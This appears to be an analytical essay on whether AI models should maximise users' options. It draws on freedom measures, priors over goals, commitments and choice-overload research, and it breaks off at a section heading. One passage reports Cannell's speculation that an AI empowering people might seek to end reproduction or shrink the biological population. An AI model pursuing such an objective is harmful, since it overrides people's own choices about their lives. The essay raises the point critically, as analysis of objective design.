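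Each axiom sounds harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, which is by the number of options. Suppose Ruth could get to work by the 9:02 train, the 9:05 train or a car. By the first axiom, having only the 9:05 gives her as much freedom as having only the car. By the third, adding the 9:02 to both keeps them equal, so the two trains offer exactly as much freedom as the 9:02 and the car. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that all sets of the same size tie, and the second and third axioms rank larger sets above smaller ones.

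Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive", and Garnett notes that they recognized that a blue car and a train seem to offer more freedom than a blue car and a red one. So at least one axiom must be rejected. The third is the obvious candidate, because a 9:02 train adds a lot of freedom for someone who has only a car but very little for someone who can already take the 9:05.

Without that axiom, someone has to judge which options are alike. The two trains are nearly identical to most commuters, but very different to someone in a wheelchair if only the 9:05 has a ramp. Garnett imagines a state that lets only heterosexual couples marry but offers many fonts and layouts for the licence. Its citizens have many marriage options but very little range, and recognising this requires knowing that whom one marries matters more than how the licence looks.

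Another fix is to leave worthless options out of the count. Romero-Medina counts only those that a reasonable person might select. This would exclude the 30 windowless basements that a landlord offered to hold for Ruth, but someone has to decide what a reasonable person might select. If a reasonable person would never join a silent monastery, the count would not fall when an assistant made it impossible for a user to join one, though a devout user would consider that a loss.

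Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) helps to explain why counting looks neutral. With no preferences to go on, an evaluator ends up counting options. With a single preference, the evaluator ranks each set by its best option, so anything below the best adds nothing. With several possible preferences, the evaluator can rank one set above another only if the first does at least as well under every preference, a relation Foster calls "effective freedom".

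Counting is therefore the method left when nobody knows anything about what is good, but all three families of theories hold that people know something about it. A company could instead replace Foster's preferences with the three theories. This ranking would be neutral among them, but it would leave options unranked whenever the theories disagreed about them.

### Two ways to treat goals alike

An assistant can estimate how likely each of its actions is to make what Ruth wants available to her, instead of counting her options. This requires a *prior*, a starting assumption about how likely she is to want each thing. There is more than one way to treat all goals alike, so a prior that does so may not be neutral.

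Suppose Ruth has just moved, and the assistant has enough money to buy her one of two passes. A college pass would let her take any of 12 evening classes. A rail pass would let her spend weekends with her father or with either of two old friends. Without a pass she can do none of these things. One designer treats the 15 goals as equally likely, while another treats learning, family and friendship as equally likely.

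| What the designer treats as equally likely | Chance that the college pass opens what she wants | Chance that the rail pass does |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 15 goals | 80% | 20% |
| Each of the 3 parts of life | 33% | 67% |

Neither designer set out to favour anything, but the first one's assistant would buy the college pass and the second one's would buy the rail pass. (Listing each class separately for five weekdays would raise the 80% to 95%.)

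Heitzig and Potham's measure supports the first designer's choice. If it counts only these 15 goals, the college pass is worth log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and the rail pass log₂ 3, or about 1.6. Heitzig and Potham also require every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal, so that the list covers whatever a person might want. If each state is a separate goal, missing the last train and sleeping on the station floor counts as much as a weekend with her father. They hope to derive the list from statistical data on human goals, which could remove such oddities but would make the list depend on what people usually want.

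The proof that links effective empowerment to reward assumes evenly spread goals, which is also a prior. On average, this prior gives each part of life weight in proportion to the number of states that describe it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers three interpretations of the spread: beliefs about one person's aims, a set of skills that someone might try, or a population of people who want different things. Each interpretation would call for different weights. Ruth's three phone calls to her father this week should change the weights if they represent beliefs about her, whereas a survey should change them if they represent a population.

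The table also assigns every goal the same value once she attains it. Even on the first designer's assumption, the rail pass would be the better buy if seeing her father mattered more than ten times as much as each of the other goals. Theories of well-being disagree about how much each goal matters. A hedonist would judge the weekends by how enjoyable they are, while an objective-list theorist might care more about the relationship.

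Cannell's argument works better for a pay rise. The rise would let Ruth buy whichever pass she wanted, so it is better than both passes under either prior. An assistant that knows little about its user should look for this kind of help first. If the rise comes with weekend shifts, though, Ruth can afford the rail pass but can't use it, and the assistant again has to decide how much her weekends matter.

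### An offer Ruth never takes up

Suppose the assistant persuades Ruth's old employer to keep her job open for a year. Her new job goes well and she never returns. The offer improved her position all year, as measured by the number of outcomes she could reach, but theories of well-being differ on whether it did her any good.

To a hedonist, the offer was good for Ruth only if it made her feel better. Perhaps she slept well in her first month because she knew she could return. If it made her restless instead, it was bad for her, and if the assistant never mentioned the offer, it made no difference to her.

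According to a desire theorist, the offer benefited her if she wanted a way back, even though she never used it. Some desire theorists would say it benefited her even if she never learned of it. It didn't benefit her if she had made up her mind and didn't care about having a way back.

For an objective-list theorist, whether the offer was good for her depends on what is on the list. If freedom is on it, the offer may have benefited her, though probably only a little if she could easily have found other work. If the list contains only knowledge, friendship and achievement, the offer didn't benefit her directly, because she would have had to go back and achieve something to gain from it.

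Before the year began, the offer could have counted as a useful fallback on all three views in case the new job went badly, but its value would have differed among them.

Ordinary people seem to distinguish having more freedom from being better off. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. asked participants in several countries to rank sets of options. A large majority ranked freedom by the number of options, but they used many different rules to rank welfare. Counting therefore fits what most people mean by freedom, which gives some support to Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, but it lacks the same support as a measure of well-being.

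### Marriage, children and mastery

An option that Ruth ignores does her no harm unless it tempts her. Commitments raise a different problem for the argument, because giving up options can be good for a person.

Sometimes people lose options only as a side effect of a choice. A pianist who practises for ten years gives up other careers but would gladly have kept them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes parents visiting fewer countries after having a child, but that isn't why they have one. A better count might handle such cases, since parents can also do things that other people can't, such as teach their daughter to swim. Having a child lowers the parents' score if the designer lists holiday destinations, but may raise it if the designer lists kinds of relationship.

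Empowerment is not a neutral objective about the good life, because it could count against having children. Cannell writes that an AI that empowers a fixed group of people may seek to end reproduction. He also finds it plausible that an AI empowering humanity would favor moving people's minds onto computers and reducing the biological population. He expects less conflict if the AI's idea of whom to empower is broad enough.

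Part of the purpose of a vow is to give up options. Suppose a man gets married, and his assistant keeps his dating profile active and pays a deposit to hold a one-bedroom flat for him. Judged by the number of outcomes he can reach, the assistant has done well, because he is married and can still do everything he could do before. But he promised to stop keeping such options, and his wife would have good reason to feel cheated. He wanted a marriage without an exit held ready, and the assistant has made that outcome unavailable by adding to his options.

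A defender of counting can reply that commitments create options too. Spouses who trust each other to stay can buy a house together, or one can support the other through a degree. Heitzig and Potham's assistant makes binding promises for a similar reason. An assistant that looked thirty years ahead would probably approve of most marriages on these grounds.

But staying married would score higher only as long as the marriage gave people more options than it took away. Suppose a woman's husband develops dementia, and caring for him leaves her able to do less each year. At some point leaving would score higher. A desire theorist could reply that staying is what she most wants, and an objective-list theorist that loyalty to him is part of a good life. A hedonist could agree that staying is better for her if leaving would make her miserable. The count would then be wrong on all three theories,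 so it wouldn't favour one over the others.

Commitments also let other people shape one's life. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximize both its empowerment and its *plasticity*, which is roughly how much the world influences what the agent does. The proof only covers maximums, so it doesn't show that ordinary people must trade one for the other. But anyone who thinks it is good to be changed by a child or a spouse has a reason to want less than maximum control.

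### What each repair gives up

One response is to weight goals by how often people pursue them. Many people want children and hardly anyone wants channel 412, so an assistant that used these weights would rarely get in the way of someone who wanted to have children. Effective empowerment is similar in that it depends on how a person actually behaves. These weights disadvantage people who want something unusual. If 5% of people want to run a restaurant and 0.05% want to enter a monastery, the restaurant gets a hundred times the weight. The assistant can correct this by watching what a particular user does, but then it is inferring what that user wants. The weights would also reflect what people have had the chance to pursue. Someone who never applied to university because nobody in her town did would get little help applying.

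Another response is to aim for what Raz calls an adequate range of options instead of as many as possible. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. The man has plenty of options, but all are trivial. Raz also imagines a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. All her choices matter, but she can think about nothing except staying alive. Neither is autonomous, because an adequate range includes large and small choices of several different kinds.

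By this standard, a married man with a job, friends and a garden probably has enough options already, and his assistant has no reason to hold a flat for him. But the standard gives no guidance on how to help people who have enough, and they may be most of the assistant's users. It also isn't neutral, because Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. A company that adopted his view would need some idea of what is worthwhile, though the company could keep that idea broad enough to include both the restaurant and the monastery.

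The assistant could also take its aims from the user and treat preserving options only as a limit on how it pursues those aims. For example, it might need the user's agreement before closing off anything important. Marriage and parenthood cause no difficulty here, because people can agree to them. The company gives up the hope of helping people without finding out what they want. The assistant also has to judge which options are important, since every ticket it buys rules something out. Misjudging this should usually do less harm than a mistake in an objective, because the assistant would often just ask one question too many.

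Finally, the company could claim only that its aims are neutral. Garnett observes that people apply the idea of neutrality to an action's aims, effects or justification. The company can honestly say that it doesn't aim to favour any way of life when it counts options. Users who disagree about the good life could share the system, but it would still benefit them unequally, because an assistant that keeps options open is much more useful to someone who likes to move every two years than to a novice monk who is trying to give things up.

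Complete neutrality may not be worth this much effort. Garnett lists several reasons for a state to be neutral, including that it may be wrong about what is good and that it shouldn't coerce people on grounds they can reasonably reject. Many liberals think these reasons have limited force, so a measure of freedom can give extra weight to the most valuable options.

The worry about coercion is weaker still for an assistant that Ruth can switch off. She can also tell it what she cares about, which she can't easily do with a state. A company can treat Ruth and the monk even-handedly by letting each say what a good life is, without finding a measure that suits both. It would then need to count options only when users haven't said what they want or don't yet know, as Ruth may not have known when the job offer arrived.

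## When more options make choosing worse

Counting options as a benefit assumes that people can choose as well from a long list as from a short one. *Choice overload* is a fall in satisfaction, or in willingness to choose, caused by having more options. Standard economic models rule it out, because people can ignore any option they don't want. Psychologists have found it in some experiments and failed to find it in many others. An assistant that has found Ruth thirty flats she could afford can't assume that she will choose better if it shows her all thirty, or that she would be happier if it showed her six.

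### Jam, chocolates and essays

The psychologist Sheena Iyengar loved browsing at a large grocery store in Menlo Park, California, but often left with nothing because she couldn't choose among hundreds of mustards or olive oils. She and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table near the store's entrance, offering 6 exotic jams at some times and 24 at others. Every visitor to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand.

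Iyengar and Lepper published the results in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that among the 249 shoppers compared, 30% of those who saw 6 jams bought one, against 3% of those who saw 24. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. Even so, about 12 of every 100 people who walked past the small display bought jam, compared with about 2 of every 100 who walked past the large one.

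Both groups of shoppers could buy the same jams because the coupon covered the whole brand, so the experiment changed only how many jams they looked at. The options a person actually compares are their *consideration set*, and an assistant can keep this set small without removing any options. For example, Ruth can look at six flats while all thirty stay available to her.

In another experiment, 67 people chose from either 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 against 6.3 out of 7). At the end, everyone could take their payment as money or as a box of chocolates. Of those who had chosen from 6, 48% took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30. Iyengar and Lepper also let students write an extra essay for course credit. Of the students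 given 6 topics, 74% handed one in, compared with 60% of those given 30, and the essays from the first group were better.

Iyengar and other colleagues later studied decisions by about 800,000 employees on whether to join a retirement savings plan. Participation was highest in plans with fewer than 10 funds and lowest in plans with 59. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since employers who offer 59 funds may differ from other employers in many ways.

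### Attempts to repeat the results

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 shoppers and found no sign of overload. Greifeneder found none with chocolates, nor did Scheibehenne with jelly beans. *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) describes further experiments in which Scheibehenne's team asked 598 people to choose from lists of restaurants, charities and music. Long lists generally did no harm, except when people knew they would have to justify their choice.

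Lusk and Norwood (2007), in *The Dual Nature of Choice*, found the opposite of the jam result. They offered 155 people on a campus either a bottle of specialty soda or $2. When there were 24 flavours, 30% took a soda, compared with 12% when there were 6. Other researchers did find choice overload with pens, coffee and gift boxes.

Lusk and Norwood also let 48 students choose whether to pick a free soda from 24 flavours or from 6 drawn at random from those 24. Of the 45 who wanted a soda, 19 asked for the smaller set, although they knew it was less likely to include their favourite. The students left one by one as they finished an exam, so they weren't trying to avoid a queue. Evidently some people want to look at fewer options and can say so if asked.

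### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To make them comparable, Scheibehenne and colleagues expressed the difference between the short-list and long-list groups in standard deviations, the same unit as in the tutoring trials. A positive effect means the long-list group did worse.

Scheibehenne and colleagues collected 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The short lists averaged 7 items and the long ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.12, so on average long lists neither hurt nor helped.

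The results varied much more than chance would explain. The jam study had an effect of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88, while some other studies found large benefits from long lists. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve, a long list hurts at least slightly (by 0.2 or more) in about 30% of settings and helps at least slightly in about 26%. Most of the spread disappeared when the researchers left out the six highest and six lowest results. A few extreme studies may therefore account for much of it, although leaving out extremes makes any set of results look more uniform.

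Some of the early evidence for overload probably reflects publication bias. Effects were 0.27 higher in journal articles than in unpublished work, after adjusting for other differences, and newer experiments were less likely to find overload. Long lists did more good when people already knew the products or had clear preferences. The effect did not depend on the country, the length of the longer list, or whether the choice was real or hypothetical.

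In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They identified four conditions that reliably make overload more likely, and found a significant overall effect of longer lists after accounting for these conditions.

### Four conditions that make overload more likely

The first condition that Chernev and colleagues identified is *choice set complexity*, or how hard the options are to compare. Ruth can choose quickly among 30 flats if one is cheaper, bigger and closer to work than the rest. The choice is harder if one has a garden, another a parking space and a third a view, because each further flat adds another trade-off. Misuraca and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Dhar in which adding attractive options made people less likely to decide, while adding unattractive ones made them more likely to.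 So ten more good flats would give Ruth more trouble than the windowless basements, which do nothing for her prospects and would do little to confuse her.

*Decision task difficulty* covers the circumstances of a choice, such as how much time someone has, how many details they must read and whether they have to defend their decision. Choosing among thirty flats is harder if the landlords want answers in ten minutes, or if Ruth has to explain her choice to a flatmate.

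*Preference uncertainty* means not knowing what one wants. If Ruth knows she wants a top-floor flat near the station, a longer list makes her more likely to find one. But if she has never lived in the city and doesn't know what matters there, she may just have another question with each new flat. Researchers who look for overload often use exotic flavours so that few participants will have a favourite, which makes overload easier to find than it would be in an ordinary shop.

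The last condition is the person's *decision goal*. Chernev and colleagues found more overload when people were mainly trying to save effort. A long list of flats is less likely to overload someone browsing for fun than someone who needs to rent one that day.

Several experiments changed one condition and kept the products the same. The table gives effects that Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated. A positive figure again means the longer list did worse.

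| Product | Easier condition | Effect | Harder condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Had an ideal in mind | −0.36 | Had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Pencils | Described by 1 feature | −0.12 | Described by 6 features | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Described by 4 features | −0.28 | Described by 9 features | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| Jelly beans | Decided to buy, then picked | −0.67 | Picked, then decided whether to buy | 0.22 |

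Each figure is based on 21 to 80 people, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. But in four of the five rows the effect changes direction between conditions, and in all five it is higher in the harder condition.

The average effect can therefore be zero even though the conditions matter. Suppose long lists have an effect of 0.4 when people are rushed and −0.4 when they aren't. If half of all experiments rush people, the average is zero. If three quarters do, it is 0.2. The average depends on which experiments researchers ran, so it is little help in predicting how a long list will affect Ruth on a particular afternoon. The significant overall effect that Chernev and colleagues report has the same limitation. It takes conditions into account, but it still applies to a particular mix of them, and everyday choices may have a different mix.

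Scheibehenne and colleagues did not statistically analyze conditions that appeared in only one study, such as some kinds of time pressure, but discussed them separately. Chernev and colleagues grouped such conditions into broader categories, which gave them enough studies to test each category. The drawback is that someone has to decide which category each experiment belongs in, often when they already know its result.

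### A best number that moves

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, ask what process would produce such contradictory results. They start by observing that nearly everyone prefers some choice to none. If too many options also do harm, satisfaction must rise to a peak and then fall as the list grows. It rises because people are more likely to find something suitable, then falls because of effort, regret and inflated expectations.

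Most experiments compare only two list lengths, so what they find depends on where the peak is. Suppose a person's satisfaction with k options is 10 − (k − p)²/50, where p is the number that suits them best. (The formula is only an illustration.) An experiment that compares 6 options with 24 would then find the following:

| Best number for the person | Satisfaction with 6 | Satisfaction with 24 | Apparent result |
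|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 6.1 | Choice overload |
| 15 | 8.4 | 8.4 | No effect |
| 20 | 6.1 | 9.7 | More is better |

An experiment with equal numbers of these three kinds of people would find an average effect of zero, even though the length of the list matters a great deal to two of the three kinds.

A condition such as time pressure could change this curve by making it steeper or by moving its peak. If it only made the curve in the example steeper, the differences in satisfaction would grow, but 6 options would still be more satisfying than 24 for anyone whose best number is 10. Moving the peak can reverse the result. Zhang and Xu prove that one pattern of inconsistency is likely to appear only if satisfaction both has a peak and conditions move that peak substantially, and they find that pattern in the published experiments. They expect familiarity with the products to move the peak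 towards longer lists and time pressure to move it towards shorter ones.

This also explains why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no curve when they plotted the effect against the length of the longer list. If each experiment's curve peaks at a different length, plotting the results together hides the individual curves. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size gives a curve of the same general shape, with a peak that moves as the person chooses more accurately.

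The argument is good but indirect evidence that overload exists, because it relies on inferring the shape of a curve from experiments that mostly measured two points on it. Experiments with many list lengths test the idea better. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports one from an online shop, in which people became more likely to buy as the number of recommended products rose, and then less likely. But the best number of products for a shop's average customer isn't necessarily the best number of flats for Ruth.

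### Sixty suggestions from ChatGPT

*Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, run in early 2023, that tested whether people mind long lists when ChatGPT writes them. All the situations were imaginary, and participants saw ready-made lists instead of talking to ChatGPT.

In the first study, 265 people imagined asking for the most popular songs and saw a list of 3, 10, 20 or 30. Average satisfaction rose from 4.3 to 4.9 out of 7 as the list got longer. In the second study, with 315 people, willingness to buy one of the songs rose from 3.3 with 3 songs to 3.8 with 60, the longest list. The differences are small, and the comparison favors long lists because 3 songs is a poor answer to a request for the most popular ones. The short list in the jam study had 6 items.

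The third study asked 440 people to imagine planning a trip to Kyoto, with suggestions from either ChatGPT or a friend who knew the city. Participants rated how much they wanted to visit the suggested places:

| Source | 3 places | 20 places | 70 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Friend | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Long lists lowered the friend's ratings but not ChatGPT's. With 70 places, though, the two sources scored about the same, so the friend mostly lost an advantage. Someone on holiday can also visit several places, whereas Ruth can rent only one flat.

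In the fourth study, 210 people saw a list of 10 or 60 places in Kyoto from either ChatGPT or an online travel agent. Interest in visiting the places was about the same for ChatGPT's short and long lists (4.9 and 5.1), but was lower for the travel agent's long list than for its short one (4.4 versus 5.2). The longer list from ChatGPT therefore did no harm, but the study doesn't show that people preferred it.

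The last study asked 251 people where they would rather get their suggestions. When they wanted up to 5 places, 7% picked ChatGPT and 81% picked the friend. When they wanted up to 50, 15% picked ChatGPT and 69% picked the friend. Most people in both groups preferred the friend, although the paper's abstract describes the result as a general preference for ChatGPT.

An online travel agent's list can overload people even though a machine usually generates it, so advice from a machine isn't always exempt from overload. Kim and colleagues suggest that people see ChatGPT's answers as tailored to their request, while a travel site's list reflects what other customers liked. They found that people who rated a list as more accurate were also more satisfied with it, though people may call a list accurate simply because they like it. Expectations could matter too. A traveller would expect a friend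 who knows Kyoto to pick from 70 places rather than send them all, but in early 2023 few people had a settled idea of how selective a chatbot should be. That may have changed now that many people use one every day.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Trip Planning*, found that people don't always like it when an assistant makes a long list and then shortens it. In one of their studies, 333 people imagined asking ChatGPT for things to do in Hong Kong and saw 15 or 30 suggestions. Some then saw ChatGPT cut the list to four, and they were less satisfied than those who didn't (5.7 against 6.1 out of 7). In another study, cutting 16 suggestions to four lowered satisfaction from 6.2 to 5.6, but cutting eight to four made no significant difference. People trusted the recommendations less after the larger cut.

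It also mattered who narrowed the options. When 130 people considered 15 activities in Key West, Florida, those who picked three themselves were more satisfied with the recommendations than those who received three picked by ChatGPT (6.0 against 5.1). But people who pick their own three get activities they like, while a ready-made list can't account for their tastes. An assistant that knew the person might do better. The two sets of ChatGPT studies also may not be independent, because each includes a study of 315 people with the same average age and share of women.

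### People who look for the best

A *maximizer* looks for the best option, while a *satisficer* stops at one that is good enough. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) measured this difference with 13 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. People who scored higher as maximizers reported more regret and depression and less happiness.

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed graduating students as they looked for work. Maximizers got jobs that paid about 20% more than satisficers' jobs, but they were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse during the search. Whether searching this way was good for them depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would weigh the bad feelings against whatever pleasure the money later bought, while a desire theorist might say the maximizers got more of what they wanted.

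Researchers disagree about what the 2002 scale measures. Some of its statements are about high standards (never settling for second best), some are about searching (checking other radio stations while enjoying the current one), and some are about finding decisions hard (struggling to choose a present for a friend). People who find decisions hard may well be unhappier, so including those statements could create a link between maximizing and unhappiness even if high standards do no harm. In *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a new scale that concentrates on wanting the best, and its scores were not related to dissatisfaction with life.

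Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, proposed separating the goal of getting the best from the strategy of searching through many alternatives. The distinction matters for an assistant because someone can have the goal without the strategy. For example, a renter might want the best flat in the city but be happy to let software search all 4,000 listings for them.

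None of this shows that shorter lists would make maximizers happier. Unhappiness may lead people to doubt their decisions and keep looking, or an anxious temperament could cause both the unhappiness and the searching. A maximizer who sees only six flats may also wonder what the assistant left out.

A better test is to give people short or long lists at random and check whether maximizers benefit more from the short ones. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite four studies that tested this, and none found that maximizing made a difference. Lusk and Norwood did find a difference. They gave 122 people the right to pick a soda from 6 or 24 flavours and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell that right. On average, the number of flavours made no significant difference to the price. But people who scored below 40 on the 2002 scale valued the larger selection more, and people who scored above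 75 valued it less. Most people scored between 40 and 70, where there was no clear effect. An assistant that shortened lists for everyone it classed as a maximizer would be acting on thin evidence, and if it shortened their job searches, it might cost them some of that extra pay.

### Helping someone with a long list

An assistant can make thirty flats easier to compare without removing any, for example by grouping them by neighbourhood. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite an experiment by Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar in which longer lists lowered satisfaction only when the options weren't in categories. The assistant could also show just the rent and the commute at first and the other details later, since choosing among pencils or MP3 players caused overload only when people had many features to read. It may be better to save photographs for the last few flats, since Misuraca and colleagues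 report that people prefer pictures to words but compare options less systematically when a large selection is shown as pictures.

If the list is still too long, the assistant can offer to filter it by something Ruth names, such as a commute under half an hour. She then knows why the other flats are gone and can bring them back. This is safer than picking six for her. People in the ChatGPT studies disliked large cuts they hadn't made themselves, and a filter she chose is less likely to hide a flat she would have wanted. If she asks the assistant to pick six anyway, it should do so and tell her how it chose.

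It can also ask whether she wants the first flat that meets her requirements or the best one it can find by Friday. Her answer is more useful than a personality score, because she may want a thorough search for a flat and a quick one for a kettle. The assistant also doesn't have to estimate how many options she can handle.

A thorough search takes Ruth little effort if the assistant does most of it, so she could have a maximizer's standards without spending her evenings searching. She might still regret the flats she turned down, particularly if the assistant told her how close the second-best one came. The assistant could ask whether she wants to hear about the runners-up, and once she has signed a lease it should stop sending her new listings unless she asks for them.

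## Options that harm even people who could decline them

Ruth can filter thirty flats by commute and ignore the rest, but filtering doesn't help when the harm comes from a single option that she fully understands and is free to refuse. An option she turns down can still tempt her, make her answerable for what follows, expose her to pressure from other people, or weaken her position in a negotiation. In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the usual argument that no such harm is possible. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a note for a philosophy class, gives that argument. Nobody has to take an extra option, so people who don't want it are no worse off, and people who do want it are better off.

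### A burger that nobody eats

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who plans in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. They give each dish two values. The first, u, is how good the dish is by the person's own judgement when choosing in advance. The second, v, is how tempting it is at the time. A menu A is then worth

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y)$$

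The person chooses the dish with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting dish on the menu, the difference in v between the two dishes is the cost of self-control.

Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2.

| Menu | What the person eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Salad, and a burger with v = 2 | Salad | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Salad, and a burger with v = 4 | Burger | 6 − 4 = 2 |

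The mildly tempting burger makes the person worse off by 2, even though they still eat the salad. If the burger's v is above 3, they eat the burger, and the menu is worth no more than the burger alone.

Kreps's formula for menus can't give this result, because in that formula an item that nobody would pick makes no difference. Measures of reachable outcomes do worse, because they count the burger as a gain. If the two lunches are the only outcomes, adding the burger raises channel capacity from 0 bits to 1. Goal-based power also rises to 1 bit when v is 2, because the person could get whichever lunch they set out to have. When v is 4, it stays at 0, because someone who set out to eat salad would fail. Goal-based power can therefore reflect a temptation that the person gives in to, but it leaves out the effort of resisting one.

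The formula measures how well things go by the morning judgement. In older models, beginning with Strotz in 1955, the person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the burger is a clear improvement only if it is better by both sets of preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer assume one stable set of preferences, so their diner is plainly better off without the burger. An assistant that sees only what someone eats can't tell which model fits. A person who always plans to eat salad but enjoys the burger every time may just be planning badly.

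In this formula, only the most tempting dish lowers the menu's value, so removing one of two equally tempting burgers would not help the person. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might add up instead. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the axiom behind this result rules out plausible kinds of temptation.

### Locked savings, staked deposits and betting bans

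If temptation works like this, some people should want to give up options even when nobody pays them to. Economists call a tool for doing this a *commitment device*. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, designed one with a rural bank in the Philippines, a savings account that stayed locked until the client reached a date or savings target they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so clients weren't compensated for the lock.

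The bank offered the account to 710 clients, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone who received the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference equal to roughly 81% of their initial savings. The estimate is imprecise, and half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit. Bank staff also visited a third group of clients and encouraged them to save in the usual way. The locked account didn't raise average savings significantly more than these visits did, though it made people about 6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings.

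By then 110 of the date-locked accounts had matured, and the owners of 109 left the money in. That suggests they liked the lock once they had tried it, although owners of nearly empty accounts may not have bothered to withdraw the money.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher device at the same bank. Smokers paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got the money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Of 781 smokers who heard the offer, 83 signed up, and on average they staked about as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. In a surprise test after a year, smokers who had been offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in a control group, of whom about 9% to 15% passed.

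The contract probably doesn't explain all of that difference. If it helped only the 11% who signed, it must have raised their pass rate by more than 30 percentage points, yet in the largest wave of the trial only 18% to 24% of signers passed the surprise test. Either chance inflated the estimate or, as Giné and colleagues consider possible, the offer led some people to quit without signing. 66% of signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. Some of them told the researchers that they had smoked less, but others may have been better off refusing the contract.

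Sweden lets people block themselves from nearly all licensed gambling with one request, for between one month and a year. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. About 9% had used the block, and 49% of those had gambled while blocked, most often at online casinos. The block doesn't cover foreign sites without a Swedish licence. By Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, a block doesn't help if it leaves open even one equally tempting site, but it still helps if all the remaining sites are less tempting.

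The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much these people would have gambled without the block. It suggests that the block fails most often for those who need it most. Among people who gambled despite it, 89% had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems, compared with 69% of those who kept to it. Even so, users interviewed for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* described the block as a relief and wanted it to cover foreign sites too, which would reduce their options further.

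### Answering for the outcome

Dworkin also argued that a choice brings responsibility. In *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Annegarn (2014) applies this argument to a future in which any parents could have an embryo's genes improved. Nobody now asks parents why they didn't make their son taller. If clinics offered extra height, parents who objected to genetic enhancement would have to defend their refusal to relatives, and years later to their son. They could refuse the treatment, but they could no longer have a child whose height was just luck. Annegarn takes from Dworkin the point that such parents might wish the choice had never existed and still oppose banning it.

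Other people's sympathy can also depend on whether someone had a choice. Stith (2011) imagines that selling organs is legal and a woman in debt asks her friends for a loan. They might reply that she could raise the money by selling a kidney. She may be right to keep it, but she gets less help than she would if the sale were illegal.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes studies by Savani, Stephens and Markus in which people who had been thinking about choice were more likely to blame others for bringing a heart attack or the loss of a job on themselves. The researchers prompted people to think about choice in general, and didn't test whether a particular new option makes people blame those who refuse it.

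Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, in *Tragic Choices* (2009), interviewed parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors normally made that decision unless the parents objected, while in the United States the parents made it. The American parents expressed more guilt and more doubt about whether things could have gone differently. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the interviews alone can't show that making the decision caused the guilt. In experiments with imagined cases, people who had to decide also felt worse than people whose doctor decided, but they were reluctant to give up the decision.

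The parents' guilt is a real harm, but it doesn't follow that doctors should decide. If nobody asked a mother who wanted to continue treatment, she might feel less guilt but have a much stronger complaint. A doctor can take on some of the responsibility by recommending a course that the parents are free to reject. An assistant that lists five treatments for Ruth's father but declines to say which looks best leaves Ruth with all of the responsibility.

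### Having to justify a refusal

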